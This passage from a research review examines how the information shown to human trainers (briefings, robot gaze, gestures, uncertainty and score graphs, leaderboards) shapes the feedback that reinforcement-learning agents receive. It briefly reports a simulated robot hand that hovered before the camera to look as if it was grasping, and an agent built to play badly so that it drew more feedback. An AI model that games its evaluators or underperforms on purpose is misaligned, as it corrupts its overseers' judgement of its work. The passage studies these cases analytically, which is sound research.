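Showing trainers recent behaviour keeps their beliefs up to date without requiring the designer to describe the agent's limits in words. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, found that even a robot indicating its choice of next action could help teachers understand its capability. But recent behaviour shows only how well the agent drives now, while the trainer's preferences will shape how it drives after training. Early clips of almost any agent look bad. A trainer who takes them as a forecast may make the same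 mistake as one given an outdated briefing, and rule out plans that the agent could have mastered.

Recent clips may also change the standard by which trainers judge. Like the people who trained MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog, a trainer who has just watched the car crash might praise a mediocre drive because it is an improvement, regardless of what they think the car could eventually do. Trainers may also react differently to an agent they have taught themselves than to one taught by someone else. Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021), in *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers*, studied that question for robots taught by demonstration.

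Combining the remedies might correct some of their faults. A designer could give trainers the measured failure rate, show them a typical success and a typical failure, say how much the agent is likely to improve, and repeat this as training goes on. Hindemith and colleagues' cup experiment supports pairing an explanation with something to watch, but it measured how well people explained errors and didn't have them give feedback for a robot to learn from.

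Whoever writes the briefing or picks the clips also gains some control over the preferences. The safe and unsafe driving videos led people to different preferences, so a company that wanted approval for a risky driving style could show its raters only smooth trips. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating people's beliefs from manipulating them. One safeguard would be to draw the clips at random from recent behaviour and publish the failure rate alongside them. An accurate failure rate still doesn't settle how cautious the car should be. Two people who know that the car fails on 1% of trips may disagree about whether a faster journey is worth the risk, and a designer who trained them to agree would be changing their values instead of their beliefs about the car.

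The algorithm can instead account for the trainer's beliefs without trying to change them. This can also help when trainers are wrong about what the agent has already done. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators were rewarding a grasp that had not happened. An algorithm with a model of their beliefs could have applied that reward to grasping instead of hovering.

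*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes adapting a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and using its internal representations to estimate what an evaluator believes about the AI's behaviour. The learning algorithm could then interpret the evaluator's feedback in light of that belief. The proposal is preliminary, and it depends on the model reproducing the evaluator's mistakes. For example, even if the model could detect that the hand was hovering, it would have to represent the scene as it looked to an evaluator who couldn't.

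## Showing hesitation, intentions and what has been learned

A briefing can give trainers an accurate idea of how often an agent fails, but to spot a particular decision it is about to get wrong, they need the agent to show something about its current state. Researchers have built agents that hesitate, look at what they are about to use, ask questions and make facial expressions, in the hope that trainers will give feedback where it is needed.

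### A robot that looks before it acts

Thomaz and Breazeal added a gaze to Sophie, the simulated robot that learned to bake a cake (Thomaz, 2006, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*). Besides rewarding the robot, trainers could now right-click on an object to guide the robot towards it. Before each action, the robot picked out the action with the highest estimated value and any others whose estimates were within a fixed distance of it, then looked at the object involved in each for one second. It therefore paused for one second when one action was clearly ahead and for four seconds when four were close together. When the trainer clicked on an object, the robot chose at random among the actions that used it.

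Later accounts disagree about the effect of the gaze. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that people gave more feedback when the agent showed uncertainty. Huang and colleagues write that people gave more informative rewards and that the agent learned faster. *Sophie's Kitchen*, a project summary from the MIT Media Lab, attributes faster learning to a design that accounted for several of people's teaching habits, and mentions gaze as one way to do so.

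The original experiment supports a narrower claim, that seeing the robot's gaze shifted people's guidance toward moments when the robot had more actions to choose from. People played the game online, some with the gaze and some without it, and everyone could give guidance. Thomaz calculated the share of each player's guidance given when the robot had three or fewer choices, and the share given when it had three or more. The share at three or fewer was 79% with the gaze and 85% without it (p = 0.015, one-tailed). The share at three or more was 48% with the gaze and 36% without it (p = 0.027, one-tailed). The shares total more than 100% because moments with exactly three choices count in both.

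| Actions the robot was choosing between | Share of guidance with gaze | Share of guidance without gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 52% | 64% |
| Three | 27% | 21% |
| Four or five | 21% | 15% |

The gaze therefore moved guidance from moments when the robot had a clear favourite to moments when it did not. Thomaz does not report whether the total amount of guidance changed, or whether the robot with the gaze learned faster. The improvements in learning she reports came from a separate comparison of robots that could and could not receive guidance. Better-timed guidance may well speed up learning, but this experiment didn't show it. The experiment also measured clicks on objects, not rewards.

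Even the shift in guidance has another possible explanation. The robot with the gaze waited longer when it had more options, while the other robot always waited for the same time. Players may have clicked more at uncertain moments because they had more time to do it. Testing a robot that paused for as long as the gazing robot, but without looking at anything, would have separated the two explanations.

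### When the agent is confident and wrong

Suppose the robot Sophie looks for one second at the object of each action whose estimate is within 0.1 of the best one. At the start of an attempt, its estimates are 0.30 for picking up the flour, 0.28 for the eggs and 0.25 for the bowl. It spends three seconds looking at all three, although any of them would be a good start. Later, the flour and eggs are in the bowl and need stirring, but misplaced praise has left the robot with an estimate of 0.60 for picking up the tray and 0.20 for the spoon. It looks at the tray for one second and picks it up. A trainer who treats a long look as a request for help will guide the robot to the flour, when guidance makes no difference, and won't stop it from picking up the tray.

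Now suppose the trainer notices the mistake anyway and gives a reward of −1. With a step size of 0.3 and no later reward expected, the estimate for the tray becomes

0.60 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.60) = 0.12.

The tray and the spoon are now within 0.1 of each other, so next time the robot will look at both. The signal draws attention to the error only after the trainer has already found it.

A signal is readable if trainers understand it as the designer intended, and accurate if it matches the agent's internal state. Sophie's short look at the tray can be both, since the robot rates the tray well above the spoon. It still misleads the trainer, because the robot's certainty is a poor guide to whether it is right. A designer who wants to direct feedback towards errors also has to compare the agent's confidence with its mistakes.

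People need simplified information to understand a model, but simplifying it loses detail, as Metz and colleagues point out. Sophie's gaze, for example, didn't show that the robot chose at random when nobody guided it, using its estimates as weights. If the tray and the spoon were the only options and the weights were proportional to the estimates, the robot would look only at the tray but pick up the spoon one time in four.

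The trainer's one clue is where the robot looks. Anyone who knows the recipe and reacts within a second can see that the tray is the wrong choice, however sure the robot is. Trainers can therefore use an agent's intended action to spot a confident error that they would miss if they saw only its level of uncertainty.

### Showing the next action and its probability

Huang and colleagues tested a signal of this kind with a learner that watched demonstrations. People taught it to sort objects into three bins. Whenever someone picked up an object, the learner indicated the bin it expected them to use, and it moved faster the more confident it was. It calculated its confidence by averaging over the rules it thought the person might be following:

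speed = maximum speed × sum over rules of [belief in the rule × probability of this bin under the rule]

For example, suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.8 to the rule "closest bin" and 0.2 to the rule "bin of the same shape". It predicts that people will choose the closest bin 90% of the time under the first rule and 5% of the time under the second. The overall probability that a person will choose the closest bin is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, so the learner moves towards that bin at 73% of its maximum speed.

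In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into bins, first without seeing its predictions and then with them. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Some people taught a learner that started with a strong bias toward the closest bin for every object, so it was confidently wrong about the outer ring. When they could see its predictions, they gave it more examples from the outer ring, and it ended up sorting significantly better.

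When the learner started with no such bias, showing teachers its predictions made no significant difference to how well it sorted. A third learner could not perceive shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring. Its teachers saw that it was getting these objects wrong and gave it more examples, and its final performance was significantly worse than without the display. The extra examples probably pushed it towards an explanation that fitted neither ring. The display did at least give people a more accurate view of how little it had learned about the outer ring. A display can show teachers where an agent is wrong without showing them that more teaching won't help.

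Everyone taught without the display first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researchers chose this order because people who saw the predictions first would have used what they learned about the robot when teaching without them. They tried to limit the effect of practice by giving people a trial task and a quiz beforehand. Practice alone would also not explain why one learner did better and another did worse.

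Showing the probability itself added little. Teachers whose learner moved at a fixed speed did about as well as those who could see its confidence, although they tended to overestimate how well it understood the outer ring.

Huang and colleagues then replaced the virtual learner with a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it predicted. Nobody told the 17 participants what the head movements meant. Nine worked out that they were connected to what the robot believed, and these nine taught it significantly better with the gaze than without it. The other eight saw an equally accurate signal but thought the robot was watching where the object came from, or nodding to acknowledge the example, and the gaze made no significant difference to their teaching. Almost nobody noticed that the head moved at different speeds. People who worked out the signal may also have been better teachers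 in other ways, so the comparison between the two groups is only suggestive.

A robot's gaze is hard to read partly because the robot may turn its head to see something, to acknowledge a person or to show what it will do next. *Deciding Where to Look* (He, Liu and Tellex, 2026) proposes treating each look as a decision the robot makes under uncertainty, and sets out a framework for comparing explicit planning with learned strategies. Telling people what the gaze means would be simpler, and Huang and colleagues suggest testing that too.

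### Gestures and questions

Some signals, such as a glance or a shrug, need less explanation. In another of Thomaz's experiments, people taught a robot called Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. The robot sometimes missed a pointing gesture or misheard a word. With half the people, it looked at whatever it had identified as the target of their pointing, and shrugged if it was confused. With the other half, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button, and people had to ask what it had learned.

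If someone pointed to the blue button and the robot Leonardo kept looking at the red one, the person could see that it had missed the gesture. Some people quickly pointed to the red button and named that instead. People who could see such cues asked the robot to point to a button 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times in the other group (p = 0.015). They finished in 105 seconds on average, compared with 176 seconds, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.082).

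In sessions with at least two errors, the gap was much larger: people with the cues took 112 seconds, against 293 for those without (p = 0.008). But judging from the averages, this comparison involved only six people with the cues and four without, and the cues could have affected whose sessions had that many errors. In sessions with at most one error, people with the cues took slightly longer, at 90 seconds against 82. The cues seem to have been most useful in sessions with more errors.

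Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, had a robot named Simon ask for particular examples. Simon learned concepts such as "snowman" (a small circle above a large one) from pairs of paper shapes. It kept a list of rules that fitted the examples so far. To choose a question, it scored each possible example +1 for every rule that would accept it and −1 for every rule that would reject it, and looked for the example whose average score was closest to zero.

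For a simpler concept, suppose a person has labelled a small red circle "yes" and a small green circle "no". Four rules remain: red, small and red, red circle, and small red circle. Two of them accept a large red circle and two reject it, so the average is 0 and either answer will eliminate half the rules. Only one rule accepts a large red square, which gives an average of −0.5, so Simon would ask about the circle.

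The robot asked for a new shape without speaking, by pointing to the shape to be replaced, looking towards a group of shapes of the right kind and size, and lighting up its ears in the right colour. When a person tested it on an example, it nodded or shook its head if all its rules agreed, added a shrug if only a majority agreed, and only shrugged if the rules were evenly split.

In a pilot study with nine people, seven saw these gestures and the other two taught a version of Simon that never asked questions or shrugged. Five of the seven misunderstood the questions. Some thought Simon was pointing at a shape that mattered, or that its ears turned red because it was angry.

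| Teachers | People | Accuracy of what Simon learned (F1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Misread the questions | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

The groups are far too small to test these differences, and people sorted themselves into the top and bottom rows by whether they understood the gestures. Still, the researchers' explanation for the bottom row is plausible. People who saw no questions worked through the possible shapes systematically, and about 16% of their examples gave Simon no new information. The figure was about 30% for people who misread the gestures, who thought the robot was keeping track for them. An unreadable signal may therefore be worse than none, because people stop relying on their own plan.

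The two who understood had other complaints. One followed every suggestion and taught all four concepts perfectly, but was sceptical when the questions stopped and added more examples just in case. The other thought it was inefficient to change only one shape at a time, and sometimes wanted to "disobey". Both wanted more control over the lesson.

There is a theoretical reason to give teachers control over the choice of examples. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) note that a learner that chooses its own questions can never learn faster than one with an ideal teacher. For a six-feature version of the kind of rule they later used with cartoon faces, an ideal teacher needs at most seven examples, while a learner asking questions needs between 10 and 64. Few people teach ideally, so questions can still help. If the teacher and the robot share the choice of examples,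 the robot has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask.

### Emotions driven by the learning error

Gaze and questions usually come from the agent's estimates of what to do. An agent can also show how those estimates are changing. After each action, a Q-learning agent calculates its temporal-difference error, the gap between how well things turned out and how well it expected them to:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value it had given this action)

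Here γ is the discount factor. In *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-Based Emotional Expressions*, Broekens and Chetouani (2021) argue that robots should express this kind of calculation as emotions, so that people can follow their learning. *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, a later paper on robot transparency, explains that a positive error produces joy and a negative one distress, while hope and fear reflect what the robot anticipates. It also notes that Broekens and Chetouani did not test whether these expressions made a robot more transparent.

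Suppose a robot expects 0.5 from its last action and receives a reward of 1, with no further reward to come. The formula gives an error of +0.5, so the robot would look pleased. Once it has learned to expect 1, the same reward gives an error of zero and its face would stay neutral. The expression shows surprise, so it fades as the robot learns, even if it learns the wrong thing. A trainer who mistakenly praises a bad action would also see a happy robot.

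Matarese and Sciutti (2020), in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, tried a version of the idea on iCub, a humanoid robot. The robot had to learn to point to five balls in the right order, and 23 people rewarded or punished it with a joystick. Each person trained it in two sessions. In one it only pointed, while in the other its face reacted to the learning error and it looked at a ball before pointing to it. If it was uncertain in that second condition, it also moved its hand around in the air before pointing, as if thinking.

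When the robot only pointed, people's feedback began on average about halfway through the movement. When it looked first, they were already giving feedback by the time it started to point. This earlier timing could help an algorithm connect feedback to the right action, or even let the robot stop before making a mistake. People also liked the robot better in the expressive session. But Matarese and Sciutti report only the timing of feedback and people's opinions of the robot, not whether it learned the sequence any faster.

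People gave negative feedback while the robot's hand moved hesitantly. The feedback was strongly negative if the robot then chose the wrong ball and slightly negative if it chose the right one. The researchers think people had noticed that the robot needed help and wanted to tell it something. An algorithm that applies all feedback to the chosen ball would treat the slightly negative feedback as mild disapproval of a correct choice.

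Matarese and Sciutti conclude that an emotional response is enough to make the robot transparent, but the expressive session changed the face, gaze and arm movements together, and the shift in timing came with the gaze. A fuller study, *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, 2021), found that movements revealed the robot's state better than facial expressions did. Gaze effectively showed what the robot would do next. Showing hesitation through uncertain movements made the robot's goal harder to read, and people sometimes misinterpreted the action. The study also identified a reliable period for collecting feedback as a reward.

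Designers could try to make the actions themselves easier to understand, without adding signals. In *What is behind the curtain?*, Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a robot's behaviour becomes more transparent when its learning algorithm accounts for people's preferences about its actions. This approach changes what the robot learns as well as what people see.

### Showing what the agent has learned

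Signals about the next action reveal the agent's policy one decision at a time. A trainer who wants an overview can watch a summary made up of short clips. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe, selects clips from the states where the choice of action matters most:

importance of a state = highest expected return − lowest expected return

If a self-driving car estimates its return (total future reward) as −1 for steering round a post and −21 for hitting it, the importance of that moment is the difference, 20. These estimates normally come from the agent, so a summary can miss what the agent hasn't learned. Suppose the car hasn't learned that driving off a cliff is disastrous, and estimates −1 for staying on the road and −2 for leaving it. The importance is only 1, so the summary shows the post but not the cliff. A summary of critical moments also gives a poor idea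 of how the car usually drives, which a random sample of clips would show better.

Sena and Howard's picture of a robot's predicted paths through a maze avoided the blind spot because it covered the whole starting zone, however confident the robot was. But the system needed a definition of success to colour the paths green or red, and in many tasks only the trainer knows what counts as success.

The interface can instead display the learned reward function, so that the trainer can judge whether the agent has understood the task. In the Tetris example from the first section, a trainer who saw the agent's new weights would probably conclude that it prioritized avoiding holes over limiting height. Yet the agent chose to make a hole because the other placement added two rows. The weights are accurate but easy to misread. Showing the predicted reward for each placement (−0.24 and −0.28) would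 make it obvious that the agent preferred the one that made a hole. This also works for a neural network, which has no short list of weights to show, but it reveals the reward function only for the placements on screen.

Questions can reveal what an agent has learned too. Suppose a robot is learning how to hand someone a cup. It has already learned to turn the handle towards the person, but doesn't know how fast to move. It shows two clips, one fast and one slow, and asks which is better. If each clip's score is

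score = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on handle × handle position),

and the handle is in the same position in both clips, the handle term cancels out when the algorithm compares the scores. The robot learns just as much about speed whether the handle faces the person in both clips or faces away in both. But if it faces away, the person may think the robot hasn't learned about the handle, and waste time trying to teach it again.

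*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) proposes choosing questions both for what the robot will learn from the answer and for what they will reveal to the person. In the cup example, the robot can do both by turning the handle the right way in each clip, without making the question less informative. In other cases, the most informative question may require showing behaviour the robot already knows is wrong, and the designer has to decide how much information to give up to avoid this.

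A revealing question can also expose a confident mistake. If the robot has wrongly learned to turn the handle away, both clips will show the handle facing away, and the person will see the problem at once. But they can't correct it by choosing between the fast clip and the slow one. They need a way to reject both clips or to show the robot where the handle should go.

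## Showing trainers a score or an uncertainty meter

A graph on the screen is easier to read than a robot's gaze, which trainers may misread, and it can cover a whole training session rather than one decision. But trainers who see a number may try to improve the number instead of the agent. Li and colleagues think this happened when they had people train TAMER agents to play Tetris. One group saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, and another saw a graph of its performance.

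### Two graphs above the board

The researchers recruited 70 people by email, on Facebook, and with flyers and posters. They excluded 19 who either never started training or came back with the wrong ID and so trained more than one agent. The remaining 51 trained an agent in a web browser as often as they liked over seven days, using one key to approve and another to disapprove.

Sixteen people saw only the game. Another 19 also saw the uncertainty graph, which gained a new bar with every piece. The bar showed how uncertain the agent was about its next placement, and it changed if the trainer gave feedback. The graph's axis was labeled only "high" and "low". The last 16 saw the performance graph, which had one bar per game showing how many rows the agent had cleared, so they could compare the current game with earlier ones.

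The instructions explained the graph to trainers who had one. The learning algorithm used neither number, so a graph could affect the agent only by changing what its trainer did. Li and colleagues expected both graphs to lead to more feedback and better agents, and hoped the uncertainty graph would direct feedback to the positions where the agent most needed it.

### What makes the uncertainty bar fall

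The agent counted as certain if its trainer had already given feedback on similar boards. It described each board with 46 numbers, such as column heights. The distance between boards x and y was

d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₄₆ − y₄₆)²].

The uncertainty was a weighted sum of the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards with feedback, starting with the nearest:

U = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

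Suppose these distances are 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. If the trainer now gives feedback on the current board, that board becomes the nearest one, at a distance of 0. The next two distances are 10 and 20, so the uncertainty falls to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6.

The formula uses the boards that received feedback but not the feedback itself. The bar therefore falls from 17.5 to 6 whether the trainer praises a good placement, praises a terrible one or presses a key at random. It also falls if the trainer contradicts their earlier feedback on a nearly identical board. The formula doesn't use the agent's estimates either, so the bar can be low while the agent rates a bad placement highest.

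The distances may also have made tall stacks look especially uncertain, because 23 of the 46 numbers are the squares of the other 23. A two-block difference in column height changes the square by 16 between 3 and 5 blocks, but by 56 between 13 and 15. Unless the researchers rescaled the squares, people who followed the bar would have given extra feedback when the stack was high and the agent was already close to losing.

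Li and colleagues knew that the measure was crude. They chose it because they expected it to bring in as much feedback as possible.

### More feedback, but no clear difference in skill

The table shows each group's averages, with the amounts of training and feedback as multiples of the control group's. The researchers measured the final score by having each trained agent play 20 games without further feedback.

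| | Game only | Uncertainty graph | Performance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Key presses | 1 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Final score (rows per game) | 927 | 645 | 1,242 |

The multiples for feedback may be too low. Li and colleagues write that people with the uncertainty graph gave "3.9 times more" feedback, but *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, an earlier paper by Li, Hung and colleagues on the same experiment, says "390% more", which strictly means 4.9 times as much. Either way, people with the uncertainty graph pressed a key more often per piece than the control group did, while people with the performance graph mostly watched the agent play and pressed a key less than half as often.

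The abstract says that performance increased with the performance graph, and the paper describes the uncertainty graph as making agents worse. Neither difference in score was statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the performance graph and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty graph). These p-values come from one-tailed tests, which consider a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.5, so if the graphs had no effect on skill, gaps this large would appear in about half of experiments like this one. The increase in key presses is more convincing, although only the uncertainty group's increase would remain significant in a two-tailed test.

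Tetris scores vary so much that comparing small groups reveals little. In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, in which some agents misbehaved to get feedback, 23 of 79 agents cleared at most one row per game in the last round of tests, while 47 cleared more than 100. With 16 people in a group, one agent clearing 5,000 extra rows per game would account for the whole gap between the group shown the performance graph and the control group.

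Li and colleagues point out that the three groups' scores stayed in the same order throughout training. A few unusually good or bad agents could have produced that consistent order, because every point on a group's curve came from the same people's agents, and when someone stopped training, their agent's final score counted towards every later point.

### Where the extra feedback went

The researchers nevertheless tried to explain why nearly four times as much feedback might produce a worse agent. They first examined which boards received feedback using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. The first combination mainly reflected the height of the stack and the number of holes, and accounted for 45% of the variation. The second accounted for 9% and reflected whether the stack was higher in the middle or at the sides.

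For the first 300 pieces, all three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, people with the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a much wider range of outlines, including many n-shaped stacks. Those in the group who kept to a narrower range trained better agents. In their earlier paper, Li and colleagues suggest that feedback on n-shaped stacks "intuitively would not benefit learning".

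This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared the groups by eye, on plots that showed each board with feedback as a coloured dot. A group that gives feedback more often will have more dots, and these will usually include more unusual boards even if people choose boards in the same way. The designers also wanted wide coverage, since they had reasoned that feedback on as many boards as possible would both lower the uncertainty bar and improve the agent.

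Wide coverage could still hurt this agent. Knox and colleagues' agents used the same 46 features, with one weight for each, and had to apply those weights to every board. The researchers suggest that fitting the weights to bad placements can make the agent less accurate about good ones.

The second explanation is that people gave careless feedback to make the bar fall. Li and colleagues tested this by simulating careless feedback in the control group's recorded sessions. Wherever a trainer had pressed nothing, the simulation added a random approval or disapproval with a fixed probability. They tried probabilities from 10% to 50%, repeated the process ten times for each trainer, and trained a new agent on each altered record.

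Random feedback gradually erases what a TAMER agent has learned, even when approvals and disapprovals are equally likely. Suppose the agent correctly predicts a reward of 0.8 for a good placement. If the satisfied trainer presses nothing, TAMER leaves the estimate unchanged. A random approval would produce an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and a random disapproval an error of −1 − 0.8 = −1.8. The average error is −0.8, so random presses pull the estimate towards zero.

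When the simulation replaced 25% of the silences, both the final score and the average uncertainty came close to those of the real uncertainty group. But after the first 400 pieces, the real group's uncertainty was lower than the simulation's, and replacing 50% of the silences fitted better. Replacing 50% fitted badly at the start, though, and gave the wrong final score. Li and colleagues conclude that people became more distracted once the agent stopped improving.

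The simulation shows that this much random feedback could lower the score, but it doesn't show that people gave such feedback. The researchers tried several probabilities and picked the one that best matched the score, which may itself have been low by chance. They also left each recorded game as it was, so the simulated trainer could not correct the agent when it got worse.

Knox and colleagues suggest a more direct test for their own experiment that would also work here. Researchers could keep the boards and placements on which people gave feedback but replace the feedback with the output of the same fixed rule for every group. If the uncertainty group's agents still did worse, the cause would be the choice of boards. If the difference disappeared, the cause would be the quality of the feedback.

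### Did people chase the number?

Li and colleagues sum up their results with the management saying "you get what you measure". When an organisation publishes a figure, people work to improve it and neglect what it leaves out. On this reading, trainers who saw the agent's score trained it to score well, and trainers who saw its uncertainty made it less uncertain.

The saying fits the amount of feedback people gave. Those who saw the uncertainty graph kept giving feedback long after everyone in the control group had stopped, and long after the agents had stopped improving, which happened within about 600 pieces. Someone who cared only about the agent's play would have had little reason to continue, but the bar rose whenever an unfamiliar board appeared, and any key press would lower it.

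But these people may have been following instructions rather than trying to improve a number. The researchers had explained the graph to them, and a high bar looks like a request for feedback. Someone who gives feedback whenever the bar is high is using the graph as the designers intended, even if some of that feedback is pointless. The trainers could also have been reacting to poor play. If the uncertainty group's agents happened to be worse, their trainers would have had more mistakes to correct, and the extra feedback would be partly a result of the low scores.

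A questionnaire completed by 38 people gives the distraction theory some support. In the uncertainty group, people who described themselves as more empathetic trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004), as one might expect if they felt sorry for an uncertain agent and tried to reassure it. But judging by the p-value, this result comes from only 13 people. It is also one of 24 correlations tested, and would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. More empathetic people in this group did not give significantly more feedback. Competitive people did no better with the performance graph, although they should have cared most about improving a visible score.

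Even if people did give feedback just to lower the number, the problem may be this measure of uncertainty rather than showing uncertainty in general. A designer could make the bar depend on whether feedback on similar boards agrees. Someone who approved one board and disapproved of a nearly identical one would then see the bar rise, so random presses would be a poor way to lower it. But no measure based only on the trainer's feedback could detect a consistent mistake. If the trainer always praises tall towers, the agent will become certain that tall towers are good.

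An additional control group that saw an irrelevant graph, such as one showing how many pieces of each shape had fallen, could have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers could then have measured how much a moving display by itself increases people's interest. No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment, even since 2025, so the effect of either graph on agents' skill remains unknown.

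### Competing with other trainers

A score may motivate people more if they can compare it with someone else's. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, ran a training game on Facebook with 85 people in four groups. One group had the plain interface and another had the performance graph. A third also had a leaderboard that compared their agent with those of their Facebook friends and all other users of the app. The fourth had the leaderboard and received notifications about their ranking while away from the game.

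People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave feedback on more pieces, and their agents cleared more rows on average. In this short paper, the researchers report no significance test for the rows cleared. Notifications raised the average amount of training but lowered the median, which suggests that a few people responded by training a great deal while the typical person did not.

The researchers also counted how often people moved the mouse over the leaderboard. People who did this more often also trained for longer and had better agents. The correlations with training time and agent performance were 0.60 and 0.72 in the group without notifications, and 0.89 and 0.67 in the notified group. These correlations don't show that looking at the leaderboard helped, because people who train for hours have more opportunities to look at it, and those whose agents are near the top have more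 reason to.

The conclusion about notifications depends on which score the researchers used. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014), another paper on an 85-person study, found that notifications did not further improve the agents' performance, and suggests that some people were teaching a more complex behaviour that suited a different measure of success. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017) reported that notifications improved learning, and that the trained agents could do better under a score that people might have been trying to maximise.

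Many versions of Tetris, for example, give a large bonus for clearing four rows at once. A trainer aiming for that bonus would teach the agent to build a tall stack with a gap at one side. The agent might then clear fewer rows before it lost, and a researcher who counted only rows would think the training had gone badly. The second analysis may therefore be fairer, but choosing a score after seeing the results makes it easier to find a benefit. A designer who displays a score should at least find out whether trainers are trying to raise it.

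The largest test of competition found little effect on what the agents learned. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. They were aged 6 to 72, and most were children. Everyone saw a graph of their own agent's performance, and some also saw the scores and ranks of the people training beside them, who were usually family or close friends.

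The researchers told half the groups to use facial expressions as well as keys, so they made the comparison once in each half. The agents learned only from the keys. The effect size r runs from 0, for no difference, to 1.

| Effect of adding a leaderboard | Amount of feedback | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| People told to use keys only | More (p = 0.05, r = 0.10) | Better (p = 0.30, r = 0.04) |
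| People told to use keys and facial expressions | More (p = 0.15, r = 0.06) | Better (p = 0.21, r = 0.05) |

The researchers conclude that competition motivates people to train agents better. All four differences point that way, but they are tiny, and neither difference in performance is significant. With this many people, a large effect would have been hard to miss. The setting may explain some of the contrast with Facebook. A leaderboard can bring people back to a game over several days, whereas museum visitors were already sitting at the screen, and the relatives next to them probably gave them some competition even without a leaderboard.

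### Playing badly to get attention

An agent can also try to get more feedback through the way it plays. Knox and colleagues' misbehaving agent kept track of how often its trainer had recently responded:

a = 0.2 × (previous a) + 1 if the trainer gave feedback on the last piece, or + 0 if not

b = 0.2 × (previous b) + 1

frequency = a / b

If the trainer has responded to every piece for a while, a and b are both 1.25 and the frequency is 1. After one silence, a falls to 0.25 while b stays at 1.25, so the frequency drops to 0.2. A second silence lowers it to 0.04. If the trainer instead responds after the first silence, the frequency rises to 0.84.

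The agent ranked the possible placements and chose at random among five of them: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the one in the middle and the worst. The less often the trainer gave feedback, the more likely the agent was to choose a bad placement, so a single silence was enough to make it play much worse.

This signal was confusing because people had been told to reward or punish the agent if they felt it was necessary. Someone might reasonably press nothing while the agent played well, and it would then start playing badly for no visible reason. Knox and colleagues do not assume that anyone consciously understood why.

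Misbehaving agents learned less than obedient ones. The researchers say they were the first to establish a causal link between an agent's misbehaviour and its trainer's attention. Their evidence is a marginal difference in feedback that appeared only after they excluded every trainer whose agent had played poorly.

This selection could have produced the difference by itself. An agent that misbehaves when its trainer gives less feedback is hard to train without constant feedback, so most of the people who succeeded with it would be those who gave a lot anyway. An obedient agent can learn from less feedback, so the successful trainers in the other group would include people who gave little. The researchers would then see more feedback from the successful trainers of misbehaving agents even if misbehaviour had no effect on how much feedback anyone gave.

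In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Knox and colleagues tested whether people would give more feedback if they didn't know they were teaching, because they suspected that teachers would stop responding once the agent seemed good enough. They told 27 people that the agent was learning from them and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and their agents performed similarly. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one, so the experiment gave no sign that deceiving trainers would help.

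A change in the instructions may have had more effect than showing trainers either a score or an uncertainty meter. The first experiment told people to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. The second told them to do so if they felt it was necessary, and comparable trainers gave less feedback, as the researchers had intended. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions, but asking for more feedback is an obvious first step for a designer who wants it.

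Knox and colleagues also warn that giving extra feedback takes effort, so an agent should not always elicit more just because it can. They suggest engaging the trainer only when the agent lacks confidence in its decisions. That would avoid much of the pointless feedback in the Tetris display study, if the agent used a better measure of confidence than the distance to the most similar boards with feedback.

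### When there is no true score

Rows cleared in Tetris are easy to count, so a designer could train an agent to clear them without any human feedback. People are more useful as trainers when nobody can define a score, for example when a robot has to hand someone a cup gracefully. The designer then has to find something other than a score to put on a performance graph.

The agent's predicted reward is always available, but it measures how well the agent does the task as the agent has learned it. If the agent has wrongly learned that the handle should face away from the person, its predicted reward will rise as it gets better at turning the handle away. A direct measurement, such as the time each handover takes, doesn't rely on the agent's learned version of the task. But people who watch that number may start to judge the agent by it, as people in the delivery game did with the statistic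 on their screen.

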